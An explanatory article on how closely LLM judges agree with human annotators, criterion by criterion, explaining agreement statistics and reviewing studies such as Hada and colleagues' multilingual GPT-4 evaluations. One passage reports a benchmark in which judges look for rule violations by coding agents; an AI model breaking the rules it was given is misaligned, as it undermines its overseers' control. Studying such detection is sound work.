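# Agreement between LLM judges and human annotators on text quality, criterion by criterion

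## LLM judges, human annotators and the criteria they score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, usually texts that other language models wrote. It replaces human annotators, who would otherwise read and rate each text. Annotators are slow and cost money, while a judge can evaluate thousands of texts in an afternoon, so researchers and companies use judges for much of this work. They usually justify this by measuring agreement, which is how closely the judge's scores match people's scores on the same texts.

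How closely LLM judges agree with human annotators depends on which property of the text they score, so a claim that a judge "agrees with humans" leaves out most of the information unless it names the property. Raters can score whether a text sounds like a native speaker wrote it, does what the user asked, includes a slur, or contains made-up information. Each such property is a criterion (many papers call it a metric), and the written instructions that define a criterion and its scores are a rubric.

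### What judges replaced

Before LLM judges, researchers mostly scored generated text by counting words. BLEU (2002), made for translation, and ROUGE (2004), made for summaries, both need a human-written reference text. The score rises with the number of words and short word sequences the generated text shares with the reference. Both measures are fast and always give the same score for the same texts.

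Scoring a text by its word overlap with a reference also goes wrong easily. Suppose the reference is "The shop shuts at six on Fridays." The sentence "The store closes at 6 p.m. every Friday" means the same thing but shares only two words with it. "The shop shuts at nine on Fridays" shares six of its seven words but gives the wrong closing time. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that overlap with a single reference penalizes valid paraphrases, which current models produce all the time.

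An LLM judge doesn't need a reference text. It reads the text and the rubric and returns a score, much as an annotator would. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed this method for chatbots, whose users ask open-ended questions with many good answers. Yang and colleagues analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that about 95% report some automatic measure. BLEU and ROUGE, which count matching words, are still among the main ones. Most authors have added newer measures without dropping the old ones.

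### What rests on the scores

In the same collection, fewer than 1% of papers used an LLM judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Papers with a judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human ratings too, so judges may not be replacing annotators. But a paper can include both kinds of score without comparing them. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, Yang and colleagues found 254 that checked it against people. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) note in *LLJ Cards* that the use of LLM judges has also spread into the social sciences.

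LLM judges' scores are now used to train models as well as to evaluate them in papers. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind of answer that received higher rewards. A program can compute the reward for a sum by checking the result, but medical advice has no such simple check, so developers have a judge score each answer against a rubric and use that score as the reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in this way on medical and scientific questions with five different judges. The results varied substantially with the choice of judge alone. If a judge misreads a criterion during training, the model learns from the misreading.

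Companies also cite automated scores when they release a model. In the system card (the document reporting a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated behavioral audit. In an earlier audit of this kind, summarized in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, one model probed the target model in about 2,300 simulated sessions, and a separate judge model scored the target's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions. These dimensions cover conduct such as honesty, which is broader than text quality, but the audit also relies on a model as judge.

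### One judgment from start to finish

The design of one early study is a convenient guide, partly because later work reused its criteria. In *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023) examined the output of a writing application in English and eight other languages. The application wrote documents from a short prompt, continued unfinished passages and summarized long ones. Human annotators and a judge, GPT-4, scored more than 7,300 of its outputs.

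Take an invented case. A notice reads: "The Hill Street library will close on 3 June for roof repairs and reopen on 17 June. Until then, please return books to the town hall." A user asks a model for a two-sentence summary that tells readers where to return their books. The model writes:

> Hill Street library closes on 3 June so that workers can repair the roof. It will open its doors again on 17 July.

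The judge's prompt begins with the task, which is to score a summary of a passage and justify the score. The passage and summary follow, and then the rubric. For linguistic acceptability, the judge must set aside the rules of grammar and consider the question "does this sound right to a native speaker?" The rubric also briefly describes each permitted score (0, 1 and 2). Hada and colleagues kept this wording close to what the annotators had read, and wrote it in English whatever the language of the text. They also prescribed a fixed output format, because GPT-4 sometimes left out scores when the instructions were plain prose. GPT-4 scored one criterion per call in one version of the experiment and all of them at once in another.

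Suppose an LLM judge gives a summary a 2 on one criterion, and three annotators give it 2, 2 and 1. Researchers must combine the three human scores before comparing them with the judge's. Hada and colleagues took the majority, which is 2 here, so the judge matches. Other studies take the mean, which is 1.67, so the judge is a third of a point too high. If the annotators instead give 0, 1 and 2, there is no majority, and the mean is 1, a score that only one of them gave. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* that the average of several people's ratings is easier to match than one person's rating, so a judge measured against the average can look better than an annotator measured against a single colleague.

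When an LLM judge and human annotators score the same few thousand texts on one criterion, they produce two columns of scores, which an agreement statistic reduces to one number.

Other judges vary the parts while keeping this shape. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, adopt a formal definition from a survey by Li and colleagues. With J for the judge, it amounts to

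(Y, E, F) = J(T, C, X, R)

The inputs are the evaluation type T (one text at a time, two, or a longer list), the criteria C, the item X and, optionally, a reference R. The outputs are the result Y, an explanation E and feedback F on how to improve the text. In the library case, T is "one text at a time", C is linguistic acceptability, X is the summary and its notice, R is empty, Y is 2, E is the justification, and F is empty because no feedback was requested. J may be one model, a panel of several, or a model with a person checking its work.

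### The five criteria

Hada and colleagues scored every text on five criteria. The last column gives plausible scores for the library summary.

| Criterion | What the rater decides | Scores | Library summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | Does the text sound right to a native speaker? | 0: not acceptable; 1: some errors, but acceptable; 2: perfectly acceptable | 2 |
| Output content quality | Is the content good in general? | 0: wrong language, repetitive, or like scraped or translated text; 1: correct but awkward; 2: high quality | 2, though see below |
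| Task quality | Did the model follow the instructions? | 0: not at all; 1: approximately; 2: perfectly | 1 |
| Problematic content | Is there anything offensive or harmful in the text? | 0: yes; 1: no | 1 |
| Hallucination | Does the text make things up or contradict its source? | 0: yes; 1: no | 0 |

A higher score is better on all five criteria, but the last two are easy to misread. A score of 0 for hallucination means that the text contains a hallucination.

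The summary reads perfectly well, but it fails on hallucination because it gives the wrong month for the reopening, and it loses a point on task quality because it omits the town hall. A summary can also have every fact right and do what the user asked, yet be worded in a way no native speaker would write: "The library of Hill Street makes closing from 3 June until 17 June because of repairing the roof. Books you can give back by the town hall."

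Linguistic acceptability is broader than grammar. A sentence can follow every grammatical rule and still sound stilted, or use a word that is technically correct but doesn't quite fit. Hada and colleagues preferred it to grammaticality partly for this reason and partly because native speakers can rate it without formal training in the language.

Output content quality concerns whether the content appeals to a reader, while task quality concerns whether the model obeyed the prompt. The rubrics blur the boundaries between criteria. The short rubric for output content quality lists "non-factual" or inconsistent text among the reasons for a 0, so a strict rater could mark the library summary down there for its wrong month, an error that already counts as a hallucination. A longer version of the rubrics, which the researchers made by having GPT-4 expand the annotators' guidelines and then editing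 the result, counts relevance toward output content quality and misinformation toward problematic content. Two careful raters could therefore record the same flaw under different criteria.

These criteria have stayed in use longer than the judges that first applied them. *METAL* (2024) contains 1,000 summaries in ten languages, which native speakers rated on five criteria, including linguistic acceptability, output quality and task quality. In 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues still scored linguistic acceptability and task quality from 0 to 2, and hallucination as 0 or 1.

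### Other names for communicative quality

Output content quality is one attempt to measure the broader concept of communicative quality, which is how well a text reads and serves its reader, apart from whether it did the task. Other studies try to measure communicative quality through clarity (is the text easy to understand?), coherence (do its sentences build on one another?) or naturalness (would a person have put it this way?). These criteria are not quite interchangeable, since a list of disconnected facts may be clear but incoherent. What each label covers also varies between studies. For example, the clarity item in Mukherjee and colleagues' prompt includes fluency and correct grammar, which brings it close to linguistic acceptability.

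Studies can use the same name for a criterion and the same texts but still define the criterion differently. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at how three papers had tested judges for fluency on SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries with human ratings. The original annotators had rated whether individual sentences were well written and grammatical, from 1 to 5. One paper gave its judge a new definition that included spelling, punctuation and word choice, with scores from 1 to 3. Another kept the original wording but told the judge that the lowest score meant "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. The third asked about fluency without defining it. If the three papers report different levels of agreement with the annotators, some of that difference may come from the wording.

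### Scoring one text or choosing between two

All five of Hada and colleagues' criteria use direct assessment, in which the rater gives one text an absolute score. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, in which the judge is given an instruction and two responses and chooses between them (*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, 2025). Human evaluation uses the same two formats (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, 2026), but a judge and the people it is compared with do not always use the same format. SummEval's annotators saw five summaries side by side, while in the papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval, the judges scored summaries separately or chose between two.

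Mukherjee and colleagues used both direct assessment and pairwise comparison to evaluate answers to health questions in Indian languages. In direct assessment, the judge scores four criteria separately, answering "yes" (2 points), "somewhat" (1 point) or "no" (0 points) for each. In pairwise comparison, it weighs clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and safety together and picks the better of two answers. It may reply "not sure" only if the answers are essentially equal or both are empty or unintelligible.

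A rater who had to choose between the two library summaries would have to weigh smooth English against a correct date, and the choice would not show which had counted for more or whether either summary was fit to print. A narrower comparison, such as which summary is more fluent, can isolate one criterion. Comparing is also sometimes easier than scoring, since a rater who hesitates between a 1 and a 2 for the second summary may have no doubt that the first sounds better.

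Measured agreement between a judge and people can change with the criterion, the rubric, the panel of annotators, the way their scores are merged, the format and the statistic. Hada and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's agreement with the annotators differed from one criterion to the next. Which criteria show weak agreement, and do they still show it with the judges of 2025 and 2026? Why do results for safety criteria, such as problematic content, differ so much from the rest? How much of the difference between criteria comes from the design of the measurement, and would remain however well the judge read?

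## How agreement is calculated and how rare labels distort it

The simplest agreement statistic is percentage agreement, the share of texts to which the judge and the annotators gave the same score. Papers also call it raw agreement, observed agreement or exact match. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between criteria, because it is high whenever the same label is right for nearly all texts. Most test sets contain little harmful content and plenty of awkward writing, so 90% agreement on harm may be a much weaker result than 90% on style.

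### Percentage agreement, kappa and F1

Suppose people read 1,000 chatbot answers and flag 10 as harmful. An LLM judge also flags 10, and 5 of these are the same.

| | Humans: harmful | Humans: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Judge: harmless | 5 | 985 | 990 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The judge and the humans agreed on 990 of the 1,000 answers, or 99%: both labeled 5 harmful and 985 harmless. But the judge missed 5 of the 10 harmful answers, and 5 of its 10 flags were false alarms. A judge that never flagged anything would also reach 99%, since it would be wrong only about the 10 harmful answers.

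Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It estimates how often two raters would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but handed out the labels at random, and then measures how far they did better than that:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

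In the example, the humans and the judge each call 1% of answers harmful. By chance they would both say "harmful" 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time and both say "harmless" 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 of the time, so P_e is 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 / 0.0198, or about 0.50.

In another example, people score 1,000 texts for natural wording. They and the judge each call 500 good and 500 bad, and they match on 750 texts, so percentage agreement is 75%. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.50. Going by percentages, the judge is far better at spotting harm than at spotting bad wording, but kappa is 0.50 for both.

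Equal kappas don't imply equal skill, though. In the wording example, the judge catches 75% of the bad texts and wrongly flags 25% of the good ones. If it had the same error rates on harm, it would catch seven or eight of the 10 harmful answers and also flag nearly 250 harmless ones. Agreement would still be 75%, but kappa would fall to about 0.04. Only the base rate, the share of texts that carry the label, has changed. The low kappa is fair for someone who wants a short list of harmful answers, because nearly everything the judge flags would be harmless. The two error rates are a better measure of how well the judge recognizes harm.

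Some papers report a weighted F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's flags that are right) with recall (the share of harmful texts that it catches) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the harmful label, both are 0.5, so F1 is 0.50. For the harmless label, F1 is about 0.995. Weighted F1 averages these two scores by the number of texts with each label, so the harmless label counts 99 times as much and the result is 0.99. Like percentage agreement, weighted F1 can be high even when the judge does poorly on a rare label, which the F1 for the harmful label alone would show.

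A percentage and a kappa also need to cover the same texts. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) computed both for 21 judges, including several models from early 2026. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 95.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.90. The formula gives 0.91 if chance agreement is one half. On the human comparisons in MT-Bench, the same model had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of only 0.51.

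Norman and colleagues attribute this larger gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). But with chance agreement at one third, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. More likely, their percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them. The gaps of 34 to 41 points they found on MT-Bench therefore probably overstate the effect of chance correction.

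### Longer scales and larger panels

On a scale from 0 to 2, plain kappa treats a judge who gives a 1 where people gave a 2 just like one who gives a 0. Weighted kappa counts large misses more heavily:

κ_w = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights penalize a two-point miss twice as much as a one-point miss. Quadratic weights penalize it four times as much, and on a scale from 1 to 5 they penalize a four-point miss 16 times as much. Quadratic weighting therefore penalizes a judge relatively little for frequent small misses. The choice of weights can change the result noticeably. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of court rulings, two annotators had a linear kappa of 0.91 and a quadratic kappa of 0.85 on the same counts.

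Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each text, averages it over all texts, and corrects for chance using the panel's pooled label frequencies. The result doesn't show which raters disagreed, which matters when one of them is an LLM. *DeepSurvey* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.658 for a panel of human experts and 0.640 after an LLM judge replaced one of them. The small drop is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of the judge's agreement with the experts, because the remaining experts still agree with each other as much as before. On a panel of five, the replaced member takes part in four of the ten pairs, so even a poor judge would lower the figure only partly.

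Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. As *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines it,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses a distance function, which sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. It can treat all mismatches alike, respect the order of the scores, or use the size of the gap between them. Alpha works with any number of raters and doesn't need every rater to score every text, which suits crowdsourced annotation. For two raters and two labels it comes out almost the same as Cohen's kappa. It is about 0.50 in both examples above, so switching from kappa to alpha does nothing about rare labels.

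### Correlation

Pearson correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the judge's and the humans' scores for the same text, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Because the formula uses only distances from the average, it ignores any constant difference between the raters. If the humans give three texts 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is a perfect 1, although they never give the same text the same score.

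Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to ranks, so only the order counts. If the judge had given 1, 2 and 5, Spearman would still be 1 and Pearson would be 0.96. On a three-point scale many texts tie, which leaves Spearman little order to measure.

Ignoring a constant difference between judge and human scores is fine for deciding which of two models writes better, as long as the same judge scores both. But the difference matters to a publisher who prints everything that scores 4 or more, because a judge that is two points too strict would reject nearly all the texts that deserve to be printed. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) addressed this with two tests. A judge first had to correlate with the human consensus at 0.80 or more. The study then computed the judge's kappa with the human annotators and compared it with the average kappa among the humans, 0.801. The judges closest to the human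 average had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816.

### When a few texts decide the result

Kappa can also be misleadingly low. Suppose human annotators and the judge each flag 2 of 1,000 answers. If they flag the same two, kappa is 1. If only one matches, agreement is still 99.8%, but kappa drops to 0.50. If neither matches, agreement is 99.6% and kappa is slightly below zero. Whether the judge looks perfect or worthless therefore depends on two answers, and a careless annotator could have mislabeled either one.

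In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0.067. Kappa is zero when only one rater gives every text the same label, because observed and expected agreement are then equal. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) found this with some of its human annotators. If both raters give every text the same score, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. The two annotators of court rulings gave one criterion a 5 every time, so they agreed completely, but neither a correlation nor kappa can be calculated for it.

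Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this pattern. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because the study's labels were deliberately lopsided, and relied on statistics that stay high in such cases. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) treated the low kappa as meaningful. In that study, three models labeled medical answers. On one label they nearly always agreed because they nearly always chose "false", but they did not agree on which few answers were "true", and those were the answers the label was meant to find.

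A low kappa can reflect both a rare label and real errors by the judge. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), judges looked for rule violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and about zero on others, which the study attributes mainly to how rare violations were. But when the researchers read the judges' reasoning, they found that the disagreements clustered in runs with very long logs, where a judge may lose track. Some of the errors were therefore probably real, even though the rare label had made kappa unstable.

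The usual remedy is Gwet's AC1, which keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels,

P_e = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of texts with a given label, averaged over the two raters. This never exceeds 0.5, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes, and it shrinks toward zero as the label becomes rare. In the harm example π is 0.01, so P_e is 0.0198 where Cohen's formula has 0.9802, and AC1 is 0.99. A related statistic, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa), sets chance agreement for two labels at one half whatever the data look like. It equals 2P_o − 1, so it is percentage agreement on a stretched scale.

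The next table applies the statistics to the two worked examples and to the judge that never flags anything.

| Statistic | Judge finds 5 of 10 harmful answers | Judge never flags harm | Even split, 750 of 1,000 match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 99% | 99% | 75% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.75 |
| F1 for the harmful or bad label | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
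| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.50 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.50 | undefined | 0.50 |

AC1 is stable, but it does not distinguish a judge that finds half of the harmful answers from one that finds none. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that AC1 can be positive even for annotators who label independently of each other. Two raters who each flagged a random 1% of answers would have an AC1 of about 0.98. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much the shared "no" labels matter. They matter if confirming that texts are harmless is a large part of the job, but very little if the job is to find the few harmful ones.

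AC1 and kappa also do not share a scale. Many papers describe kappa with the bands of Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" but admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary.

The kappa bands don't apply to AC1, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same diagnoses, so under the same bands their agreement would be "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1.

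The choice between kappa and AC1 matters much less when labels are more balanced. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) had people and a judge mark voice assistants' replies as pass or fail in *MSI-Bench*, and about 60% passed. The judge agreed with people 82.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.63 and an AC1 of 0.67.

### Averaging over raters

A person's rating reflects the quality of the text and the person's taste, mood and mistakes. When researchers average several people's ratings, these individual differences largely cancel out. Averages therefore correlate more strongly than single ratings do, even if the raters are no better.

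*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives enough figures to see how much this contributes. In its benchmark, models translate English sentences into another language and back. Three small LLM judges then compare the result with the original and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. Three professional linguists scored 300 of these pairs with the same rubric.

A single judge and a single linguist correlated at about 0.65 on average. The mean of the three judges and the mean of the three linguists correlated at 0.78. Averaging alone explains the rise. If raters use the scale about equally widely, the correlation between two three-member means should be

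r_JH / √[((1 + 2r_JJ) / 3) × ((1 + 2r_HH) / 3)]

where r_JH is the average correlation between a judge and a linguist, r_JJ between two judges, and r_HH between two linguists. The judges correlated with each other at 0.83 and the linguists at 0.71, so the formula gives 0.65 / √(0.887 × 0.807), or about 0.77.

Burkert and colleagues conclude from the 0.78 and the 0.71 that the judge panel matches people at least as well as people match each other. But the 0.78 is the agreement between two averages, while the 0.71 is between two individuals. The same arithmetic shows what fairer comparisons would look like.

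| Compared with | LLM judge or judges | Another person or other people |
|---|---|---|
| One linguist | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| The mean of three linguists | 0.72 (calculated) | 0.79 (calculated) |
| The mean of three linguists, using the mean of three raters | 0.78 | 0.88 (calculated) |

In every row the judge does somewhat worse than a person would. A single judge would correlate with the three-person mean at 0.72, which looks slightly better than the 0.71 between two linguists, although the judge agrees with each linguist less than they agree with each other. This is the advantage that Mukherjee and colleagues warned about, and it arises because a mean contains less of any one person's noise. A fair test gives a person the same target, by comparing each annotator with the mean of the others. (Annotators who disagree a lot also limit how high any judge can score.)

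*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) calculates its judges' kappas against the combined labels of five experts, then compares them with the kappas between pairs of experts. This comparison is again uneven, but the paper also reports the judge's kappa with each expert separately, from 0.66 to 0.88, which avoids part of the problem.

Pooling the verdicts of several LLM judges can also improve agreement with humans, though it can't remove a bias that all the judges share. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges had kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the human consensus. Their majority vote reached 0.74, which was above their average of 0.66 but no better than the best judge alone.

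### Averaging over texts

Researchers can also average the scores of many texts by the same model. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, collected answers from 25 models. People and a panel of three LLM judges rated 300 of the answers on five qualities, such as how guarded or deferential each answer was.

For individual answers, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Contreras then averaged the same ratings for each model, about 12 answers per model, and correlated the human and judge averages across the 25 models. The correlation rose to 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness.

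For ranking models, the relevant correlation is the one between model averages, and for filtering or correcting individual answers, it is the one between answers. A judge that correlates with people at 0.14 on single answers is close to useless for picking out deferential answers, however well the averages correlate. The correlations between averages are also imprecise because they rest on only 25 models, and even the 0.38 for deference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

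Averaging also does not remove systematic errors. The judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with the models' average word counts at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. The judges were largely measuring length, and averaging over more answers per model would not have changed that.

Correlation also rises when a sample contains a wide range of quality. Two raters who often differ by half a point will still rank texts that range from 1 to 5 in much the same order, but they may disagree on the order of texts that all deserve between 4 and 5. Contreras picked the 300 answers partly by judge score, to cover the whole range, and notes that this favors agreement. Burkert and colleagues also took equal numbers from four score bands, although most translations in normal use score near the top. This probably makes a high correlation easier to reach than in everyday scoring, though they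 call it a more stringent test.

### What a report must state

To compare a judge's agreement on harmfulness with its agreement on natural wording, a reader needs to know how many texts the raters scored, how many received each label from the humans and from the judge, and how often the labels matched. A reader can't tell from "99% agreement" alone whether the judge found any harmful answers. The four counts in the harm example are enough to compute every statistic in the table of worked examples. For longer scales, the equivalent is a grid that counts the texts with each combination of human and judge scores.

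The report also has to specify the exact statistic, including the weights or distance function and how ties were handled. *Multi-Label Agreement* recommends choosing the main statistic in advance and reporting it with the frequency of each label and at least one alternative statistic. A confidence interval is particularly useful for rare labels because it shows how much a few texts could have changed the result.

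Agreement on two criteria can be ranked only if researchers measured both in the same way. Comparing one judge with one person, one judge with a panel's average, and averages per model are separate measurements. Criteria also can't be ranked if researchers selected the samples differently, for instance at random for one criterion and evenly across the scale for the other. Human-human agreement needs to come from the same texts as judge-human agreement, with the same statistic and the same amount of averaging. If a judge has a kappa of 0.50 with people on both wording and harm, but people reach 0.55 with each other on wording and 0.90 on harm, the judge agrees with people nearly as well as another annotator does on wording, but much less well on harm.

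## Linguistic acceptability and communicative quality

In 2023, GPT-4's agreement with native-speaker annotators on linguistic acceptability depended on the measure used. Its weighted F1 with them was 0.89, close to the 0.92 they reached with one another, but its kappa on the same scores was only 0.05, barely better than chance. Later studies have tended to find weak agreement, with some large exceptions.

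### GPT-4's agreement on five criteria

Hada and colleagues had three annotators score each of their texts. They compared the annotators with one another and GPT-4 with the annotators' majority score. These are the results when GPT-4 scored one criterion per call:

| Criterion | Weighted F1, annotators | Weighted F1, GPT-4 and majority | Fleiss' kappa, annotators | Fleiss' kappa, GPT-4 and majority |
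|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Output content quality | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Task quality | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Problematic content | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

The criteria rank in nearly opposite orders by weighted F1 and by kappa. Task quality was GPT-4's worst criterion by weighted F1 but its best by kappa. On acceptability, GPT-4 came close to the annotators by weighted F1, but its kappa there was among the lowest. On problematic content, it had a perfect F1 but a kappa of zero because almost none of the texts contained any.

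Hada and colleagues relied on F1 and percentage agreement, and warned correctly that kappa can mislead when most texts get the same score. But weighted F1 has the opposite problem of overstating agreement. A judge that gave every text a 2 would reach a weighted F1 of 0.89 if the majority score was 2 for about 93% of the texts. Most texts in the study did get good scores, so GPT-4 could have come close to 0.89 without distinguishing natural writing from awkward writing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the agreement came from GPT-4's habit of giving high scores.

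GPT-4 seems to have missed many of the flaws that people noticed. A shortage of bad texts doesn't fully explain its kappa of 0.05 either, because the annotators scored the same texts and still reached 0.41 with one another. GPT-4 also had the easier task, since it only had to match their majority.

### The lean toward high scores

For the three criteria scored from 0 to 2, Hada and colleagues grouped the texts by whether all three annotators agreed, two agreed or none did. GPT-4 mostly gave a 2, even when the annotators disagreed or scored lower. In Brazilian Portuguese and Chinese, the annotators disagreed in 26% of cases, and GPT-4 almost never gave those cases a 0 or a 1. The pattern was similar in Japanese and Czech.

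It isn't always obvious how a judge should score a text when annotators disagree, but if two of them give a 1 and the third gives a 2, the majority has found a flaw that a judge giving a 2 has missed. Developers most need a second opinion on the texts that divide annotators. Across all five criteria, GPT-4's weighted F1 was 0.97 in English but 0.78 in Japanese, where the annotators reached 0.91 with one another. A company that relied on GPT-4 alone could have overestimated the quality of its Japanese output.

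Evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues from the same year that found more lenient ratings in languages with less training data. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tests language tutoring in ten African languages, found instead that GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers on most criteria. The gap was smaller for coherence and naturalness, which the paper interprets as stronger agreement. However, a small gap between averages is weak evidence of agreement, because two raters can have the same average and still disagree about which answers are good.

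### Shuffled words and other prompts

To test whether GPT-4's acceptability scores reflected the quality of the language at all, Hada and colleagues shuffled 10% of the words in each text and had GPT-4 score it again. GPT-4 gave lower scores to some of the shuffled texts, most often summaries. Shuffling made no difference to the scores for Chinese or Japanese documents written from a short prompt.

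The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may be less sensitive to Japanese and Chinese, or that their word order is flexible enough to allow some shuffling. Flexible word order is a better explanation for Japanese than for Chinese, which relies on word order for much of its grammar. Another possible reason is that neither language puts spaces between words, so a program that split the text at spaces before shuffling it would have left most of it intact.

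GPT-4 passed this test in some cases, but the test was easy because shuffled words are an obvious flaw. A judge that can detect them may still miss a phrase that is merely stilted.

Changing the prompt hardly affected agreement:

- **All criteria in one call:** the F1 for acceptability was 0.88, compared with 0.89 for one criterion per call. The F1 for content quality stayed at 0.80.
- **Detailed rubrics:** the F1 for acceptability was again 0.88. Kappa rose from 0.05 to 0.09, and GPT-4 may have become slightly less generous.
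- **Scored examples:** showing GPT-4 two to six texts with the annotators' scores made no significant difference.
- **Temperature:** this setting controls how random a model's output is. At zero, GPT-4 gave the same score and justification five times out of five. Higher temperatures reduced its agreement with people.

GPT-4's errors were therefore stable, and asking it again would not have removed them.

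### Summaries written badly on purpose

The same group built *METAL* to get around the shortage of bad texts. GPT-4 wrote two summaries for each of 1,000 news articles in ten languages, one meant to score well on the five criteria and one meant to score badly. The researchers kept one summary from each pair at random, which left 480 "good" summaries and 520 "bad" ones. They trained the annotators, reviewed samples of their work and had them redo ambiguous cases.

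GPT-4 was much better at spoiling the content of the summaries than the language. Annotators gave the lowest score for task quality to 26% of the good summaries and 39% of the deliberately bad ones. For acceptability, they gave the lowest score to 11% of the good summaries and 15% of the bad ones, and a perfect score of 2 to 65% and 62%. But over a third of all the summaries scored below 2 for acceptability, so a judge could no longer do well by always giving a 2.

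The next table averages the weighted F1 over the ten languages, with GPT-4 using the detailed rubrics.

| Criterion | Annotators with one another | GPT-4 with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Output content quality | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Task quality | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hallucination | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Problematic content | 0.97 | 0.90 |

In the 2023 data, acceptability had one of the smallest gaps between GPT-4 and people. Here it has the largest, followed by content quality. The averages also hide enormous differences between languages:

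| Language | Acceptability, annotators | Acceptability, GPT-4 | Task quality, annotators | Task quality, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Swahili | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Bengali | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

In English, GPT-4's ratings were close to the annotators' on acceptability and much further from them on task quality. In Japanese, the reverse was true. GPT-4 could evidently process Japanese well enough to judge whether a summary covered the article, but its acceptability ratings were very different from those of native speakers. The native speakers agreed with each other almost perfectly, so noise in their ratings can't explain the difference.

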